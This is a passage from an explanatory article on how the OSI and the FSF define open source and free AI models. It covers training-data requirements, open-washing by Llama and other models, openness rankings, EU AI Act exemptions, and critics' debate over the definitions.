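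So the objection is weak against a demand for available data, at least for models of this size. Some open-weight models in 2025 had a trillion parameters, and none of these three projects shows what a model that large could do with published data. The objection is much stronger against a demand for freely licensed data. Comma proves that a developer can comply, but complying made the model perform considerably worse.

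The FSF accepts that drawback. Its speakers called the standard "aspirational" and said some models might have to be broken down and rebuilt to meet it. They expected small models, whose data is easier to manage, to become more important. When someone asked whether the free software movement should build its own large model from free data, the speakers said the FSF would like to promote such work but would probably leave it to others.

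Another version of the objection is that few people could use the data, because training a large model takes a data centre. At the panel, julia ferraioli compared this with the early days of free software, when most people could not recompile the core of their operating system but still benefited from the work of those who could. The same applies to training data, since a university might search it for private information or errors on everyone's behalf without training a model.

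A strict rule could create a practical problem for Debian by removing programs from its main collection. Mo Zhou proposed such a rule in April 2025 but withdrew it before a vote. In an appendix that Debian published, Zhou noted that some models might satisfy the OSI's definition but not the proposed rule, and mentioned the FSF's parallel work.

The rule was awkward to word. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, lumin (2025), who wrote the proposal, pointed out that a more traditional wording would have said that a model under a licence compliant with Debian's guidelines did not comply with them. That sounds contradictory, but it matches the FSF's position that a developer can put a free licence on the weights and still withhold what users need.

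### Medical records and images of child abuse

The FSF's concession for medical models applies only if the model does a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. All its software must be free, and the developer must distribute the whole application in a form that lets users train it further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

A hospital might train a model to recognise skin cancer from photographs of its patients, then publish the weights, the code and a full description of the photographs, but not the photographs themselves. Another hospital could train the model further on photographs of its own patients. The OSI could call this release open source, while the FSF would call it nonfree but might excuse the second hospital for using it. The two organisations would disagree more about the label than about what the hospitals should do.

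By February 2025, the FSF was less certain about the concession. Its slides that month listed as an open question whether using an application without available training data is morally justifiable at all. Kooyman told the panel that the FSF had traditionally considered nonfree software unethical, and that it was struggling with applications that people build for ethical reasons but whose data they cannot release.

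A member of the FOSDEM audience raised the case of a model that detects images of child sexual abuse, which developers must train on images that nobody should publish. The FSF's speaker replied that such cases would not change the line between free and nonfree. The speaker said the FSF was still asking itself whether a nonfree system might sometimes be morally justifiable. The speaker also hoped that a strict rule would make developers look for solutions that do not violate people's privacy, since "it's very easy to give people an out".

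That hope is reasonable for medical data, because some patients will agree to have their records published, but children cannot consent to the publication of images of their abuse. The conditions for an excusable medical model are also difficult to apply here. If the developer distributes the detector's weights, people who trade in these images can alter the images until the detector no longer recognises them. The law also allows very few organisations to hold such images, so hardly anyone else could train the detector further or retrain it from scratch.

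## Open-washing and what each standard does about it

Many AI companies call their models open while withholding much more than data that there is good reason to keep private, such as a hospital's photographs of its patients. Critics call this open-washing, and the Free Software Foundation (FSF) calls the misuse of "free" "freewashing". *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), a review of what people mean by openness, mentions two common forms. Some developers publish a model under a licence that restricts its use, and some publish the weights without the code that trained them. They often withhold the training data too.

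### Llama and the restrictive licence

Meta's Llama models are the best-known case of open-washing. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its licence required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. It also forbade everyone to use the model's output to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Definition rules out discrimination against particular groups and fields of endeavour, so a program with these terms could not count as open source. The FSF judged the licence of Llama 3.1 nonfree in January 2025. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes Llama 2 as "never open source".

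Meta did not release Llama 2's training code, and it said little about the two trillion tokens of training text beyond calling them a mix of publicly available online data. Llama 2 would therefore have failed both organisations' standards for AI even under a free licence.

Meta's defence, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) quoted to its affiliates in February 2025, was that there is no single definition of open source AI. That is a fair point about training data, on which the OSI and the FSF still disagree. But it does not justify the licence's restrictions on users, which have been incompatible with open source since 1998. Stephen O'Grady, an industry analyst, made this argument in RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge* (2024) and contrasted Meta with Google. Google called its Gemma model open but said that it did not meet the OSI's definition of open source, which shows that companies can publish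 a restricted model without open-washing it.

### Open licences on incomplete releases

The OSI's trial reviews of 2024 included several models with the opposite fault. The Open Source Initiative lists the results as follows:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM, Starcoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

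Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral had standard open source licences on their weights, but they failed the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) because their developers had left out other things it requires. Someone who checked only the licence would have approved all three, so the OSAID catches a kind of open-washing that the older definition was not written to detect.

The developers of the five models that passed had all published the training data or the means to reassemble it, so none of them needed the OSI's exception for data that a developer cannot share. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how that exception works in practice.

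The OSI describes these results as a learning exercise and "not certifications of any kind". It does not assess individual systems, so no OSI examiner will contact a company that wrongly calls its model open source AI.

### Surveys that score each part of a model

Others have done some of that checking. In July 2023 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, launched a public table called Opening Up ChatGPT. It soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe it as the first global openness index for instruction-following language models. In a 2024 paper on open-washing and European law, the two researchers examined more than 45 systems and concluded that many were open-weight at best.

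Their current project, the European Open Source AI Index, uses 14 criteria. Five cover the data, weights and training code, six cover documentation, and three cover licensing and access. The index covers the base model and the finished product separately because many developers fine-tune a model that someone else trained.

In July 2025 the index ranked 99 popular text models. OLMo came first and Pythia eighth. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 55th, Llama 4 was 63rd and Llama 2 was 91st. The project has since criticized individual releases more harshly. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists an article from August 2025 that accuses Proton of setting "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant Lumo. Another, from December, found that the Mistral 3 models set no new standard for openness. A third traces open-washing back to 2018, when Google marketed its language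 model BERT as open source. BERT still came 20th in the July ranking, which suggests that most later developers have released even less.

A ranking like this can't show whether a model is open source, because a developer can make up for withholding one part by releasing others. Tülu, a model that AI2 made by training Llama 3.1 further, ranked 16th, while Llama 3.1 itself ranked 67th. AI2 published the data and code for its own share of the work, which raised Tülu's score. But nobody outside Meta can inspect the data behind the base model, so Tülu would fail both the OSI's test and the FSF's. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, partly avoids this problem by reporting a model's availability separately from its transparency.

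In RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), O'Grady sorted 68 leading models by the vocabulary that the G7's digital ministers had just approved. Twenty-eight were closed. Of the other 40, half had open source licences on their weights and half had restrictive ones. None came with enough training code to count as open source AI. DeepSeek came closest, with the code for one stage of training. OLMo and Pythia would have done better, but O'Grady left them out because he considered them uncompetitive.

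Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" the OSI asks for. OSI-approved licences seem more common. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), five of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report had one, though the OSI warns that this does not mean they meet the OSAID.

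These counts measure what companies withheld, not how many open-washed, because a company that withholds its data and calls its model "open-weight" is describing it correctly.

### What the label is worth in European law

In the European Union, the open source label can bring a developer legal exemptions as well as good publicity. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. The European Commission (2025) confirms in its guidelines that developers are exempt from these two duties for models that are released under a free and open source licence and meet certain conditions. Developers of such models who are based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All these developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish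 a summary of the training content.

The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* that a model qualifies only if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds that the developer must not make money from the model. Selling optional services alongside it is acceptable, but demanding users' data in exchange for access is not.

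The exemption's requirements for training materials are well below both the OSI's and the FSF's. A developer can qualify without releasing the training code or any of the data, and the summary it must provide is less than the full description that the OSI requires. Llama 2's licence would not qualify, since it withholds rights from some users. The exemption therefore rewards companies for incomplete releases, as long as the licence is not restrictive.

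The Commission is stricter about monetisation than either organisation. WilmerHale notes that offering a model under two licences counts as monetisation. A developer who releases a model with all its data under the GPL, and sells a second licence to companies that dislike the GPL's terms, would therefore lose the exemption even though the free version could satisfy both the FSF and the OSI.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", so calling such a model open source does not free its developer from the documentation duties. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category, and Meta used nearly four times that for the largest Llama 3.1. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of these models must also notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, even if they are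 open source.

### Four releases under both tests

The table below applies both standards to four kinds of release. The hospital is the imaginary one with the skin cancer model, except that here it also trained the model on public images and released those images. The last column gives the matching label from the G7's voluntary vocabulary.

| Release | Open source under the OSAID? | Free under the FSF's 2024 position? | G7 label |
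|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: restrictive licence, no training code, hardly any description of the data | No | No | Weights Available AI |
| A leading open-weight model of 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3: weights without the data recipe | No | No | Open Weights AI, or Weights Available AI if the licence restricts use |
| The hospital's model: all shareable data released, the rest described | Yes | No, though using it may be excusable | Open Source AI |
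| Comma: code, weights and data all released, and all the data freely licensed | Yes | Yes | Open Source AI with Open Data |

Of these examples, the two organisations disagree only about the hospital. They would also disagree about OLMo, whose published data is not all freely licensed. If the OSI went by the text of its definition, they would also disagree about a company that describes its training data thoroughly but chooses to keep it private.

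Despite these disagreements, the models that most people mean when they complain about open-washing fail both tests. Llama does, and so does an open-weight model whose developer publishes neither its training data nor an adequate description of it, however good its licence.

### Whether the OSI's definition weakens the term

Some critics think the OSI has made open-washing easier. Tom Callaway, an open source strategist at Amazon Web Services, called the treatment of data a loophole. He warned that making data optional would "devalue the meaning of 'open source' in all other contexts", in a passage quoted by a reader, paulj, in LWN's *Comments on "OSI readies controversial Open AI definition"* (2024). The reader disagreed and cited the Quake engine, which is free even though its game data is proprietary. That precedent fits AI models poorly because their weights depend on the training data.

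*The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) quotes Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition. He fears that once AI has its own definition, somebody will write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the rights that companies find troublesome, and that each company might eventually have one. But the OSI's AI definition gives companies that want to drop those rights little direct help, since it allows no restrictions on use.

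Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, objected to how the OSI chose its standard. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he argued that the OSI had very few systems to study and insisted on a definition that some existing system could meet, which biased it towards treating whatever the first developers had done as legitimate. He contrasted this with the original definition of open source, which came more than a decade after free programs were in wide use.

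Kuhn did not claim to know the right answer. He thought that freely licensed public data was the ideal but that some compromise might be acceptable, and he expected the question to take at least ten years to settle. In the meantime, he wanted the OSI to withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations, and he announced that he would run for its board to make that happen. He also warned that the mistake would be hard to correct later, because the OSI would struggle to tell developers that a system it had accepted under version 1.0 was no longer open source.

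The trial results count partly against Kuhn. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first companies to release powerful models, and all of their models that the OSI examined failed. The models that passed came mostly from research groups that had published their data. Kuhn's criticism of the method is harder to rebut. If five models with published data could pass, the OSI could have required published data and still had real models that qualified.

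The OSI's board defended itself at the All Things Open conference on 29 October 2024, the day after the release. Brockmeier (2024) reports in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* that board member Gaël Blondelle said vendors were already using "open source" for things that clearly were not, and that without a definition for AI "we would have lost some ground". Another board member, Thierry Carrez, sympathized with the critics but thought the goal was to repeat the success of open source software, which would take more than translating the old rules.

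When asked how to fight open-washing, Pamela Chestek said the OSI relies on the community for "communal shaming", which she thought was probably the most powerful method available. Kuhn attributed this reliance to the OSI's early failure to secure a trademark on "open source", which left it with no legal means of stopping Meta from using the term.

Google's careful wording for Gemma suggests that shaming works on companies that care about the definition, but Meta had ignored the older definition for more than a year despite constant criticism. Chestek pointed out that a model with a commercial restriction is not open source, and that nobody needs to examine the information about its data to know this. A restrictive licence is therefore much easier to expose than an inadequate description of training data, which somebody can find only by reading hundreds of pages of documentation and knowing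 what is missing.

A study of model licences in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) found custom licences that imitate the language of open ones while restricting use. It suggested a more practical check, in which Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, would make developers choose a licence when they upload a model and then validate it. This would catch many licences like Llama's, but it would not detect a missing dataset.

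### Giving up the term or grading openness

O'Grady would rather have no definition of open source AI. He argued in October 2024 that source code is only one part of a model, and often a minor one, so any definition would need compromises that take a long time to explain, while critics could answer in one sentence that the OSI no longer required everything. People might then doubt the original definition too. A company like Meta that had ignored the old rules would probably ignore new ones.

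O'Grady suggested that AI developers use a new name instead, such as "public AI". Some software companies had settled on "Fair Source" after they wanted to add commercial restrictions to open source and its defenders told them to find their own term. By June 2026 he thought "open weights" had become the new term for AI by default, since no major competitive model met the G7's criteria for open source AI. He also reconsidered the old argument that nobody would use a definition that was too strict, and wondered whether that had ever been a bad thing.

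This would protect the meaning of "open source" for software. It would be less useful to someone who wants to know what a model was trained on, because developers could correctly call a model "open weights" and still keep its training data secret.

In 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts, and the resulting framework appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. According to Mark Surman's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026), it considers data, code, weights, documentation and other parts separately, and how the openness of each affects who can inspect, use and build on a system. The framework deliberately names no correct level of openness. A developer could report that its weights are open and its data closed, and readers could decide whether that is enough for their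 purposes.

Before the OSAID was finished, a commenter on the OSI's forum objected to an earlier scheme of this kind. In a reply in the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, the commenter wrote that formalising degrees of openness plays "into the hands of the open washers". The commenter compared their argument to Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative in the early 2000s, which let some people see Microsoft's code on restrictive terms, and asked for another column in the table showing whether each system passed or failed the definition.

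The objection is strongest where a company can use a partial score in its marketing. For example, a developer that releases only its weights could advertise a model as "open" and cite a framework that recognises open weights. The G7 tries to prevent this by asking anyone who describes an AI model as open to state at least which components are available and with what restrictions.

Many users of these models already think in terms of components. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that they care more about practical usefulness and control than about formal definitions. They routinely acknowledge that they could not afford to retrain a large model, so the full training pipeline would be of little direct use to most of them. The study still supports guarding the term "open source", but it argues that critics should be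 more precise about what they call open-washing, since partly open releases can be useful too. However, being useful does not make a model open source.
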